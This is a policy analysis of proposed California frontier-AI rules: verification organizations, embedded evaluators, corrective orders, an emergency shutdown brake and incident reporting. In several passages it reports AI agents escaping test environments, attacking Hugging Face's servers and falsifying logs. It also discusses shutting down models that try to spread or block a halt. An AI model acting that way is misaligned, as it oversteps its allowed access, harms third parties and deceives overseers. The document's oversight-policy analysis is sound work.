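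The Act allowed the Commission to fine these developers from August 2, 2026, by up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Firm A, with $4 billion in revenue, 3% would be $120 million, compared with SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation. The possible fine gives the Commission much more leverage than California has, but four months is too little time to see how it will judge a company's idea of acceptable risk.

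New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 are closer to SB 53. The American Enterprise Institute says all three are built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Their differences affect how developers are checked more than what level of safety they must meet. RAISE gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, whereas SB 53 normally allows 15 days. CSIS notes that New York, like California, dropped a requirement for outside evaluation before its bill became law. Illinois kept the requirement, so a developer there must let an outsider examine its work. That could expose a weak test like Firm B's, but CSIS still counts the law as light-touch.

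Like GovOps, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee in Britain wants the government, "accountable to Parliament," to decide what risk is acceptable. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), was published on November 18, the same day as the California report, and finds ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. The first is that Britain has not defined acceptable harms or risk thresholds. The committee also found the controls on training, internal use and containment insufficient, and it wants stronger safeguards for irreversible releases.

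The committee suggests that Britain may need several approaches at once, including a legal duty on developers to prevent harm. This duty would be performance-based, but it would work more like a general principle than a numerical limit, so regulators or courts would have to decide what it requires. Britain currently has no law on frontier AI safety, and its AI Security Institute relies on companies' voluntary cooperation to test models. *Guardrails for growth* is advice, like the GovOps report, and would set a level of safety only if the government acted on it and defined the thresholds.

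An American proposal from November would go further. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), which has no named author, would have federal agencies define hazard levels for AI models and the safeguards each level requires. The agencies would include the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the Department of Energy's national laboratories, along with defense, intelligence and health agencies. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would test them against real incidents and publish them within six months.

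This design combines two kinds of rule. A test of a model's abilities would set its level, and the level would determine the required safeguards, so two companies with equally dangerous models would have to protect them equally well. It is the only one of these approaches designed to set how well each model must be protected, but the levels do not exist yet, and the proposal has no legal force.

It is modeled on the Department of Energy's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sets for laboratories. The comparison works well for the safeguards but less well for deciding which level an AI model belongs in. The Department of Energy can sort a facility largely by the amount of radioactive material inside, which is measurable. Biologists assign a known virus to a level based on its known effects on people. For a new AI model,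 the agencies would have only capability tests, in which a low score may mean that the testers missed something. To allow for this, they could place every new frontier model in a high level until its developer produced good evidence for a lower one. Developers of harmless models would then pay for precautions they did not need, at least for the first few months.

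## Who would check compliance, and what follows a failure?

Newsom signed two laws on outside checks of AI systems on September 9, 2026, nine days before he issued the executive order that led to the GovOps report. SB 813 lets the state recognize independent verification organizations (IVOs). AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity (Fox-Sowell, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026).

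Neither law makes a frontier developer hire a verifier. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, described its standards as voluntary, and in September Newsom asked GovOps about compulsory verifiers, which he would have had no reason to do if the law already required them. The November proposal would make this voluntary system compulsory.

### Auditors and verification organizations

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of the bill as it stood in June, describes IVOs as "effectively super-auditors." Any registered auditor could check an AI system against a "minimum compliance standard" based on what state law already requires. An IVO would also have the expertise to apply an "advanced safety standard" and so judge whether a system substantially exceeds the legal minimum. A seven-member commission would have written both kinds of standard,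 but under the bill Newsom signed, GovOps sets the criteria for IVOs.

This division of labor fits poorly with the November proposal, which would have IVOs verify that developers meet a compulsory minimum, a job the June bill gave to an ordinary auditor. Lawmakers could easily give IVOs both jobs, but they would have to change the definitions.

They would also have to decide what happens when a company fails a check. The June bill said that failing to meet one of its standards would not by itself make a company liable. Newsom's executive order describes IVOs as bodies that review models for safety risks and "make recommendations to address identified risks." An IVO with only those powers would have a state credential but could not require a company to fix the risks it found.

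In the same order, the Governor set a deadline under each law. GovOps must post the application requirements, procedures and criteria for IVOs by May 1, 2027. By December 1, 2027, it must complete the first stage of the auditor register and begin the second. Organizations cannot apply until they know the criteria, so California is unlikely to have a recognized IVO before the summer of 2027.

The Legislature set up a framework for AI auditors before requiring any audits because the committee concluded that the lack of one was the main obstacle to an audit requirement. The committee listed seven bills since 2025 that had at some point included independent audits, on subjects from health care software to companion chatbots. None had produced an audit requirement by July 2026. The California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups had argued that nobody could rely on AI auditors without professional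 standards, certification and a duty of confidentiality.

The Chamber also opposed SB 813, which offered a framework, unless the Legislature amended it. It argued that seven commissioners could not know enough to set standards for fields as different as health care and transportation. It also complained that the bill did not say whether the standards had to go through the state's ordinary rulemaking process. The first objection would be weaker for a body that dealt only with frontier models. The second is fair, because companies can face heavy pressure to meet a nominally voluntary standard and should be able to comment on it first.

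### Regulatory markets

The idea of IVOs draws heavily on the work of Gillian Hadfield, one of GovOps's four advisers. In a 2020 paper, Hadfield and Jack Clark proposed "regulatory markets", in which a government sets the goals and licenses private regulators. Each company must hire one of these regulators, which compete on price and on how well their methods work. The government monitors whether the companies under each regulator meet the goals, and can revoke the license of a regulator that lets them fall short.

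Hadfield and Clark used commercial drones as an example, because an attacker might be able to fool the AI models that steer them. If a government set a maximum accident rate, one private regulator might require its clients to run a particular test, while another might monitor their drones in flight. The government could count the accidents, so it would not have to know in advance which method was better.

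Supporters of SB 813 described it in similar terms. The Omidyar Network, a philanthropic group, told the committee that the state would set "desired public-interest outcomes" while accredited experts verified whether AI systems achieved them. Andrew Freedman's group, Fathom, sponsored the bill, and Freedman congratulated Hadfield by name when the GovOps report came out. Fathom's sponsorship is a reason to discount his praise a little, since the report recommends compulsory work for the organizations Fathom campaigned to create.

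GovOps's proposal is only partly a regulatory market. How much IVOs can compete on methods depends on the kind of standard the state writes. If the state requires that no model escape its test environment, IVOs could compete to find the best way of checking. They would have little room to compete if the state instead required test computers to have no internet connection, because they would only have to check whether a connection exists.

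The harder problem is that a regulatory market works by comparing results, and catastrophes, the results that matter most here, are very rare. If a lenient IVO has four clients, each with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, the chance that all four avoid one for ten years is 0.99^40, or about 67%. For a careful IVO with four clients at 0.1% each, it is about 96%. After ten years, the state would probably see two clean records and could not tell from those records which IVO deserved to lose its license.

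The state would therefore have to compare IVOs on something more common, such as how often models escape their test environments. OpenAI's 80 losses of control suggest there would be enough escapes to count, if developers reported them honestly.

### Verifiers inside the laboratory

Newsom had asked about placing IVOs inside the labs for "periodic audits and evaluations," and GovOps took up the idea of embedded evaluators. The evaluators' usefulness would depend on what they could see, how long they stayed and who received their findings.

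Other proposals give some idea of the access they might get. The committee's analysis describes three:

| | What the outside checker may see | How often | Who gets the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois law, signed in July 2026 | All materials reasonably necessary for the audit | Every year | The state attorney general and emergency management agency can see the full report; the public gets a summary |
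| Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill of June 2026 | Unredacted materials, staff and records | Twice a year, with ongoing verification | A federal center, which can refer cases to the US Attorney General |
| Anthropic's proposed framework of June 2026 | The unredacted risk report and system cards, and the most capable models, with answers to relevant questions | Regularly | The public, in a review that the evaluator writes |

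Access to the most capable models is important because the models that attacked Hugging Face included an unreleased one. But an evaluator looking for similar attacks would also need logs of what agents did as they ran and a map of the network around them. METR and Redwood Research, which investigated the attack, could study only the 18 days that OpenAI agreed to. An embedded verifier with a legal right of access could choose which dates to study or watch the agents as they run.

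A permanent inspector helps because someone who sees a laboratory's agents every day learns what their normal activity looks like. An annual auditor has to reconstruct it from records, and in the Hugging Face case the agents had falsified some of them. But the order's phrase "periodic audits" would also cover an IVO that is based on site and runs its tests four times a year. If the Legislature wants an inspector present during risky experiments, it will have to write that into the law.

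People who work in the same building for years also tend to become sympathetic to each other. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at nuclear power plants and normally limits each one to seven years at the same plant. An AI laboratory changes much faster than a reactor, so seven years would probably be too long, but replacing the inspection team every six months would lose much of what it had learned.

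None of the three reporting arrangements suits an urgent discovery. Suppose an embedded verifier notices that some AI agents are contacting an outside company's servers. An annual report to the Attorney General would come far too late. The verifier would probably call the developer's security team first, since only the developer can stop the agents, but if that were the only required report, the state would learn only what the developer chose to pass on. A simple rule would require the verifier to notify the developer and the state at the same time.

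Verifiers would also need legal protection when they make that call. SB 53's whistleblower protections do not cover contractors, and an embedded verifier would not be the developer's employee. Confidentiality matters too, because each outsider with access to the weights is another person a spy could bribe or deceive. Verifiers can do most of this work on the developer's computers without holding a copy of the weights. Anthropic's framework offers a reasonable compromise. Evaluators may not copy or disclose confidential information but are otherwise generally free to publish their concerns.

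### Who chooses and pays the verifier

IVOs could lose clients by being strict, as health inspectors would if restaurants hired their own. The problem could be extreme for IVOs because there are so few large frontier developers. An IVO with four clients that fails one of them risks losing a quarter of its income, and more if the others leave after hearing about the failure.

The GovOps report leaves it to the Legislature to decide who chooses and pays IVOs. Charlie Bullock of LawAI called this an encouraging sign in comments that the Governor of California republished. GovOps at least recognized the questions and did not settle them in the companies' favor. But much of the proposal's value depends on the answers, and companies will have plenty of opportunity to lobby over them.

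Esther Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment, published in 2013, on pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid their auditors, who regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. Those auditors reported far more honestly, and their factories then cut their pollution. The conflict of interest is the same in California, but rechecking would be harder because judging whether an AI model is safe is harder than measuring smoke. This would also make lenient auditors harder to catch.

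Under Anthropic's framework, an evaluator should have no financial interest in the developer, and reviewers should have no major conflicts of interest. A narrow reading would bar an evaluator from owning the developer's shares but not from depending on its fees. Anthropic separately suggests government funding or "pooled funding" so that evaluators do not depend on any one developer. For example, eight developers might each pay $5 million a year into a fund, and the state would pay the IVOs from that $40 million.

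Pooled funding does not help much if developers still choose their IVOs, because the lenient ones would get most of the work and money. The state would have to assign IVOs, or at least limit the choice. But assignment weakens the competition that regulatory markets rely on, and the state might assign an IVO that knows little about the developer's systems. As a compromise, the state could let a developer choose an IVO from a short list for a fixed term of perhaps three years, during which the developer could not fire it.

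The state could also punish leniency. The June version of SB 813 called for procedures to suspend or remove auditors, with conflicts of interest and material misrepresentations in their reports among the grounds to consider. Illinois requires the lead auditor to sign the audit report, which must describe the audit's methods and any conflicts. These measures should deter outright dishonesty, but they would do less to stop an IVO from making every close call in its client's favor, because no single call would look like misconduct.

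Another option is for the government to do the testing. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of a proposed federal framework, notes that there are only about five frontier laboratories, so government testers could be faster and more independent than private assessors, who would have to start from scratch. Government testing would remove the commercial conflict, but government testers can come under political pressure instead. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), officials at the Commerce Department's AI testing center, an independent division, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. The request raised concerns about the center's independence. A governor could put similar pressure on a California agency, so public testers would need protected budgets and terms of office too.

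### How many people could do the work

The number of qualified evaluators is hard to estimate, partly because California has yet to define the qualifications. In a letter opposing AB 1405, the Chamber of Commerce and its allies called today's AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent." They had an interest in saying so, but people who favor audits describe a similar shortage. Anthropic's framework includes money for "nascent organizations seeking to become evaluators," and Ziosi and colleagues think California must strengthen its evaluation ecosystem.

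California would need about 80 people to check eight large developers, plus specialists for particular tests, if each company had an embedded team of ten, which is a guess. The state could find that many people, but they would need to understand frontier models, and the best-paid jobs for people who do are at the companies they would be checking. An evaluator who hopes to work at OpenAI next year has a reason to be lenient however the state arranges the IVO's fees, so the law might need a waiting period before verifiers can join a developer they have checked.

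California will also have to compete for auditors. Illinois already requires annual audits, and News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that dozens of countries want mandatory audits. It adds that lawmakers are still learning about the job and its pitfalls.

More demand should eventually produce more evaluators. In 2025 the committee would have given the profession until 2030 to grow, but people had little reason to train as evaluators without a legal requirement. A compulsory system could start with the few most dangerous activities, such as tests with reduced safeguards, and cover more as IVOs hired people. Requiring full coverage in 2027 would be worse, because it would produce 80 evaluators who only know how to fill in the forms.

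### From a failed check to an order

Suppose Firm B, the invented developer with $900 million in revenue, must pass the ten-day test by ten outside biologists before releasing a new model. On the third day, the model gives one of the biologists useful instructions for growing a pathogen.

At present, Firm B could release the model despite the biologist's findings. Under the proposal, the state could require corrective action, according to Thomas Woodside's summary of the report. It might order Firm B to withhold the model until the firm improved the safeguards and passed a retest.

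Unlike a penalty for past conduct, a corrective order changes what a company does next. California now has to ask a judge for such an order. Attorney General Bonta did so in his suit against OpenAI, but he filed it four months after the attack on Hugging Face. An agency that could issue corrective orders itself could have acted as soon as it learned of the first escapes.

The public accounts of the report assign this power to the state without naming an official. GovOps will know the most about the IVOs, Cal OES receives the incident reports, and the Attorney General has the lawyers. GovOps or a new technical office would probably be the best choice for routine orders, because judging whether Firm B's new safeguards are good enough takes technical expertise rather than legal or emergency expertise.

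The Legislature would also have to decide how much weight an IVO's finding carries. If a failed check led automatically to an order, a private organization could in effect stop a product launch, and a careless IVO could seriously harm a developer. If officials reviewed each finding first, the state would need its own experts, which hiring private verifiers was partly meant to avoid. A workable division would be for the IVO to report what happened in the test and a state official to decide what to do about it. The official could act quickly when the facts are clear, as they are with Firm B, and order a second test when they are not.

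Firm B could then appeal, which in California normally means asking a court to set the agency's decision aside. It matters whether the order stays in force during the appeal. If an appeal automatically suspended the order, Firm B could release the model the same day and spend a year in court. But keeping a mistaken order in force through a slow appeal could seriously damage a company that had done nothing wrong. Short deadlines for the court would reduce both problems.

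An order also needs a penalty for disobeying it. SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation is about ten hours of Firm B's revenue, so the firm might rationally ignore an order and pay the fine. A penalty for each day of disobedience would be harder to treat as a cost of doing business.

### The emergency brake

Corrective orders depend on having time to fix the problem. For emergencies, the report proposes letting state officials order the immediate shutdown of AI systems "they deem dangerous," according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026).

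Newsom has since described something more gradual. In San Francisco on December 1, he said of the kill switch that the industry had discussed for years, "No one can find it." He said his administration had in mind "an emergency brake that can throttle and then ultimately can slow down." McCormick (2026) reports both statements in *Gavin Newsom Wants an Emergency Brake on AI. Here's His Plan*. The remarks are compatible with the report if the brake's final setting is a complete stop. Bullock had expected this part of the report to be "kind of silly" but was pleasantly surprised by what it says about emergency shutdown powers.

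A popular model has no single off switch because it runs as many copies at once, on thousands of chips in several data centers, some of which may belong to other companies. To stop it, the developer needs an accurate list of the copies, a way to halt each copy without the model being able to block it, and someone with the authority to do so at any hour. The "verified risk-containment protocols" that the Governor of California announced in November would presumably have to cover all of this.

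An IVO could check such a protocol with an unannounced drill. It would order the developer to stop part of its system, measure how long that took, and look at network traffic to confirm that nothing was still running. Stopping 9,990 of 10,000 copies within a minute would be excellent for ordinary maintenance but poor for a model that was trying to spread. Newsom's September order asked about having an IVO verify the switch continually, which makes sense because a developer that adds a new data center can easily forget to connect it to the switch.

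A gradual brake also makes it easier for officials to act on incomplete evidence. For example, they might first cut the agents' internet access, then limit how many could run, then suspend the model's use in the company's own research, and only after that stop serving it to customers. A complete shutdown of Firm A's only model would cost the firm about $11 million in revenue a day, and a hospital or bank that relied on the model might suffer more. An official whose only option was a complete shutdown would probably wait for better evidence. Cutting internet access for a day during an internal test costs very little, and it would have stopped the attack on Hugging Face.

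Requiring a hearing before the first order would keep officials from acting quickly in an emergency. California restaurant inspectors who find an immediate danger to public health can already close a restaurant on the spot, and the owner can ask for a hearing afterward. A similar power over AI would need a clearer trigger than a system that officials "deem dangerous." A statute could list specific triggers, such as agents attacking outside computers or a developer refusing to obey a corrective order about a serious risk. It could also make the emergency order expire after a few days unless a judge extended it, which would limit the harm from a mistake or from an official with a grudge against the company.

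The brake could stop a release of model weights or isolate a system while a theft was in progress, but it would not work once the weights had been published or stolen.

At the same event, Newsom promised another executive order telling Cal OES, GovOps and other agencies to speed up their preparations so that "they can hit the ground running on implementation." The order cannot give those agencies authority over private developers, but they could draft procedures and hire staff while the Legislature debates.

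### Incident reports that arrive in time

The state cannot order a shutdown if it does not know that anything is wrong. SB 53's reports were mainly meant to help officials learn about risks over time, and 15 days is a reasonable deadline for that. A shutdown power requires much faster reports on a much wider range of events.

GovOps recommends widening the range of incidents that companies must report, as Newsom had asked. A good definition of a reportable incident would probably include any case in which a model gets outside its test environment, even if no one is hurt, because whether harm follows is partly a matter of luck.

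The reporting deadline would affect whether the state learns of an attack while it is still going on. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about 60 hours. If OpenAI had noticed it after 10 hours and had been required to report it within 24 hours, the state would have heard by hour 34, about 26 hours before the attack ended. Under New York's 72-hour limit or SB 53's 15-day limit, the report could have come after the attack was over. Lawmakers could set a short deadline for ongoing incidents and keep the 15-day limit for those that have ended, which would also spare Cal OES from treating every minor escape as urgent.

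OpenAI says that it did not notice the attack, so no deadline would have started. This is the best argument for combining incident reports with embedded verifiers, who might see what the developer misses. Victims could also report attacks, since SB 53 already requires Cal OES to accept reports from the public, and Hugging Face knew about this attack well before OpenAI did. But Hugging Face may not have known whose agents were responsible, so Cal OES would have needed a quick way to ask every large developer whether the agents were its own.

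More reports would also help the state judge the IVOs. If one IVO's clients keep having escapes that the victims discover first, the state has a reason to examine that IVO's work long before a catastrophe. The share of incidents that outsiders found first would be a fairer measure than the number of reports, because an IVO that looked harder would find more incidents and could appear worse on a simple count.

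Cal OES would need staff who can read a developer's report in the middle of the night, work out whether 50 stray agents are a nuisance or the start of an attack, and decide whether to wake the official who can order a shutdown. The IVOs and the laboratories will be trying to hire people with the same skills.

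## Should the state or the companies set the standards?

Newsom and Governor-elect Becerra both argue that companies have a conflict of interest. In the governor's November release, Newsom accused President Trump of leaving regulation to the companies, "allowing the fox to guard the henhouse." Becerra said, in a statement the governor republished, that companies "do not get to grade their own safety" and that trust comes from verification, "not pinky promises." Neither remark shows that a state agency would write better standards, because a company may have every reason to want a lenient standard and still know far more than the state about what a good one would contain.

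### Why a company might choose too little safety

A developer gets most of the profit from its frontier model but would bear only part of the harm from a catastrophe. Suppose a safeguard would cost Firm B, the invented developer with $900 million in revenue, $20 million a year and would lower the yearly chance of a $10 billion disaster from 1.5% to 0.5%. Counting everyone affected, the safeguard would prevent an expected $100 million of harm a year, five times its cost. But if Firm B would go bankrupt after paying $1 billion in damages, the safeguard would save the firm an expected $10 million a year, half its cost, so a firm that considered only its own finances would not buy it.

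SB 53 barely changes this calculation, because Firm B does not break the law by omitting a safeguard it never promised. A state minimum could require the safeguard, but the state would need to know roughly what the safeguard costs and how much it helps, and nobody has figures as precise as these.

Companies also care about more than money. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that a careful company can start a "race to the top." Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says many recruits join the company because of one of its responsible practices, and he asks them to tell the employers they turned down why. He says those employers then become much more interested in the practice.

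This is plausible for practices that recruits can see and rivals can copy cheaply, but less plausible for expensive ones. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic was among the four companies that weakened or dropped their promises to pause development at certain danger points. Amodei concedes that competition also drives a race to the bottom, and he wants legislation as well.

A common minimum would protect careful companies from being undercut by rivals that save computing power by monitoring their agents less. Developers that fall below the law's thresholds or do no business in California would not be covered, so they could still undercut careful companies. Foreign competition matters to Amodei, who rejects a general pause partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

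### The 2025 case against relying on disclosure

In November 2025, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation criticized SB 53 in a paper titled *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*, quoting Newsom's verdict that the law "does a little, not enough." The group argued that a developer could comply while admitting in its framework that it did essentially nothing about catastrophic risks because it thought them unimportant. A developer that had promised more could drop the promise by publishing a new policy, the group said, and one that found a substantial catastrophic risk in a model already in use would not have to reduce it under SB 53.

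SB 53's first year supports some of this argument. Anthropic and OpenAI did not publish empty frameworks, and OpenAI's was specific enough for a watchdog to accuse the company of breaking it. Publicity, or the companies' own concern about the risks, apparently prevents the extreme case of an empty framework. The group's point about known risks has held up better, since SB 53 let OpenAI decide whether GPT-6 Astra's safeguards were good enough for release.

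The paper also argued that SB 53 cannot keep up with the technology, but mainly as an objection to copying the law at the federal level. Congress can take years to amend a statute even when members agree on the change, so the group wanted a federal agency to be able to adjust which developers and incidents the law covered. The group expected California to manage without an agency with that power because the state's Legislature passes hundreds of bills a year. That now looks optimistic, because in July 2026 the attack on Hugging Face exposed a gap in SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident, and the definition had not changed by early December.

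Americans for Responsible Innovation said a better model was the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature had passed. That version required developers to have reasonable safeguards and to avoid releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. New York's final law is closer to SB 53.

### What the companies and advocates want

AVERI, the nonprofit that promotes outside auditing, supports a state minimum and wants it soon because frontier AI "is not waiting on the legislative calendar." The Secure AI Project also backs state action. Leonie Kessler, one of its policy directors, warned that failing to control runaway self-improvement could lead to large-scale cyberattacks, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). Both groups exist to promote stricter AI oversight, so their support for the report is unsurprising.

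OpenAI opposed SB 53 in 2025 but asked California to strengthen it in August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face. In between, it published a plan for federal rules. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, the Institute for Security and Technology's critique of that plan, found that OpenAI had covered preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, in far more detail than the methods for measuring risk, the thresholds or the institutions that would carry out assessments. A company can reasonably want one national rulebook instead of 50 state ones, but if Congress enacted preemption first and left the rest for later, OpenAI would for a while face neither state standards nor working federal ones.

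Anthropic backed SB 53 as a disclosure law but by the following June wanted binding rules. Amodei (2026) explains in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in 2023 and 2024 it was unclear what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so detailed legislation might have created pointless paperwork while missing the real dangers. He expected disclosure to supply the evidence for more precise laws later. Anthropic's shorter companion to the essay, also titled *Policy on the AI Exponential*, reports that its model Claude Mythos Preview has since found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities. Amodei concluded from this that the risks had arrived.

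His argument is stronger for binding rules on cyberattacks than for rules on other risks. In June, he wrote only that biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious risks from autonomous AI "may not be far behind." OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face the next month, which strengthened the case for rules on loss of control. The evidence on biological weapons has changed less.

Anthropic's proposal also goes less far than GovOps's. In its Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic (2026) suggests that a government agency could fine a developer or stop it from deploying further models if the developer's own risk assessment or an independent evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe. An optional safeguard would forbid the agency from acting on its own assessment, so it could not decide for itself which risks were "significant." If lawmakers adopted that safeguard and Firm B described its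 model's help with growing a pathogen as a moderate risk, the agency could not block the model on that ground unless an independent evaluator found the risk significant.

Amodei's November essay proposed further legislation, including mandatory audits, evaluators inside the labs and limits on the pace of development. These ideas received a "chilly reception outside Anthropic," according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026).

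The Chamber of Progress, an industry association, wants the new Congress to set AI safety standards (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*), so it may disagree with GovOps mostly about which government should act. Others in the industry would rather have no new rules. KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* (2026) described venture capitalists and founders in San Francisco as ebullient about the White House's hands-off approach.

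Newsom also asked Congress and the president to adopt California's framework or use it as a floor, according to Newsroom America. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, notes that they may still face resistance from the White House. Attorney General Bonta told reporters he was "not holding [his] breath" for Congress and that California had a particular responsibility because the industry is based there. His argument is persuasive as long as Congress does nothing, but a good federal standard would remove much of the need for a state one.

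### What companies know that the state does not

The most common objection to state standards is that regulators often lack the information to make complicated economic trade-offs, so their rules can be burdensome without being effective. Amodei himself raises this objection and links it to the economist Friedrich Hayek.

Setting a standard, though, requires both estimating how likely a model is to cause harm and deciding how much risk the public should accept. Companies usually know more about the likelihood of harm, but that gives them no special right to decide how much risk is acceptable, just as a factory's knowledge of its chemicals does not entitle it to decide how much of them to pour into a river.

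The state can also draw on the companies' knowledge. Americans for Responsible Innovation suggested building minimum standards from the best practices that emerge from companies' own commitments. SB 53 makes this easier because it requires large developers to publish their frameworks. If two developers already store their agents' logs where the agents cannot edit them, an official can require the same of every developer without doing original research. But the state would also copy mistakes that the whole industry shares. In early 2026, a rule based on common practice for isolating models during testing might have allowed arrangements as weak as OpenAI's.

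This objection is strongest against prescriptive rules and numerical limits. It is weaker against management-based rules, which let the company propose the plan. However, the official judging the plan then depends on the company for most of the information.

Aviation shows both the value of a regulator and the danger of relying on a company's knowledge to regulate it. Amodei wants AI regulation modeled on agencies like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), with technical testing, audits and the power to block or reverse the release of an unsafe model. Commercial flying in the United States has become extremely safe under the FAA. But the FAA let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and the agency did not fully understand a new control system that could push the plane's nose down. Two 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people.

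The FAA made this mistake despite having decades of experience and thousands of staff, so a new California agency could easily make a similar one. But the FAA then kept the plane on the ground for 20 months while Boeing fixed it, and SB 53 gives no California official a comparable power over a frontier model. The comparison is also imperfect because an airliner's design stays much the same for years, while a developer may replace its best model within months.

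### Rules that go out of date

A rule could be obsolete by the time it takes effect. If the Legislature passed a bill in September 2027 and gave an agency nine months to write the standards, a test based on today's methods would take effect in mid-2028, about a year and a half from now. The American Enterprise Institute prefers to start with disclosure for this reason. It made this argument about prescriptive rules in general in October 2026, a month before the GovOps report came out.

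A bad rule can also keep a poor practice in use. Suppose the state required ten outside biologists to test each model for ten days, and someone then created an automated test that caught more problems. Firm A, the hypothetical developer with $4 billion in revenue, would have to keep paying for the old test and might not buy the new one. The state could let companies use any method they show is at least as good, but it would then need someone to judge whether they had shown it.

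Waiting to legislate is also risky. Amodei cites the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. If a legislature waits for a perfect bioweapons test, the models that should have been tested may already be in wide use by the time the test exists.

The usual reply is to let an agency revise the standards. Anthropic proposes reviewing which developers the rules cover at least once a year, and using agency rulemaking to keep the guidance up to date. A December bill by state Senator Josh Becker would go further by having Cal OES review and adjust its limits on self-improving AI every quarter. Frequent changes help a standard keep up with the models, but quarterly ones make it harder for a company to plan a project that takes longer than three months.

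Company-written frameworks change much faster than regulations, but this flexibility is an advantage only if companies use it to improve their frameworks. They don't always do so, as when they weakened their promises to pause.

Test scores could become obsolete, which is a good reason to keep them out of statutes. That risk doesn't justify leaving every safeguard to the companies, because some rules, such as a ban on internet connections during dangerous tests, could still make sense in ten years.

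### The cost to smaller companies

Large companies can support a rule because it hurts their smaller rivals more. In June, the libertarian magazine Reason complained about this sort of regulation in *The age of stupid—and self-serving—AI regulation is here!* (2026). Suppose compliance with a state standard cost every developer $10 million a year. That would be 0.25% of revenue for Firm A, 1.1% for Firm B, and 3.3% for Firm C, the smallest of the three invented companies, with revenue of $300 million.

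Any rule with a fixed cost has this effect, including SB 53's requirement to publish a framework, but the form of the standard affects how much compliance costs. Disconnecting some test computers costs much less than keeping ten evaluators in the building all year. Becker said in December that the cost of independent evaluation under his bill was still undetermined, Focal News reported.

A state can exempt smaller companies. Anthropic proposes covering only developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold, and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Firm C would be exempt under that test even if it spent $900 million on research, and so would any dangerous model it built. Trade groups complained in 2025 that SB 53 was too easy on small developers with risky models, and California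 cannot fully address that complaint without imposing costs on smaller companies.

California's record also does not suggest that large companies generally expected the rules to protect them. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that SB 53 emerged weaker after tech industry lobbying. If the industry had seen regulation mainly as a barrier against newcomers, it would have had less reason to fight it. Anthropic is an exception, and its framework would require several things it already does. That is a reason to look closely at where Anthropic wants the thresholds, but it does not make the proposal wrong.

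The same lobbying is a problem for supporters of state standards, because it may bring the state's standard close to what the industry wanted. CSIS found that through June 2026 the strictest state bills had failed, while laws that mirrored industry practice had passed. The politics may be changing, since the summer's attacks came later and Becerra has promised to move quickly. But if the bill turns out like SB 53, California could set a minimum that every large developer already meets.

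### When the minimum becomes the maximum

Once the state sets a minimum standard, careful companies may stop exceeding it. Firm A promised to have 20 outside biologists test each model for 30 days, or 600 person-days. If the state required 10 biologists for 10 days, Firm A could change its framework and cut its test to 100 person-days. Customers might not object, because the model would still meet the official standard. Newsom raised a related worry in 2024, when he warned that SB 1047 could give the public a false sense of security.

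The public might still be safer. Firm B would have to raise its testing from two person-days to 100, and an attacker will look for whichever model is easiest to misuse. Firm B's employees got dangerous instructions within a morning, while Firm A's biologists found nothing in 20 days. A minimum that catches Firm B's problem could easily be worth more than the last 20 days of Firm A's test. This reasoning works less well for loss of control than for misuse, because less testing at Firm A could let a dangerous model escape no matter how much Firm B improves.

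Lawmakers can also make it risky to stop at the minimum. Anthropic proposes that complying with a federal regime should not by itself give a company immunity from state-law liability, or even a presumption in its favor. If California applied the same principle to its own standard, a court could ask why Firm A had abandoned a test it once considered necessary.

This objection applies mainly to rules with a fixed pass mark. A management-based rule asks each company to deal with its own risks, so there is no single number at which companies can stop. Even under such a rule, companies may copy whatever plan the regulator last approved.

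### Staff and political pressure

Any state standard needs people who can apply it, and the harm from having too few depends on the rules. If nobody at the state reads the frameworks that SB 53 requires, bad practices continue and few people notice. Bonta says his office is monitoring compliance with that law. If companies needed the state's approval before each release, a staff shortage would also delay good models. For example, if eight developers each released four models a year, the state would have 32 reviews to do. If each review took a team six weeks, the state would need four teams working 48 weeks a year. With only two teams, half of the models would still be waiting at the end of the first year.

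A shortage of experts is a bigger problem for management-based rules than for rules that require specific measures. An inspector could learn fairly quickly to check that a test computer is disconnected, but judging a company's written safety argument takes someone who could have written one. Private verifiers would help, but a state official would still have to decide what to do with their findings.

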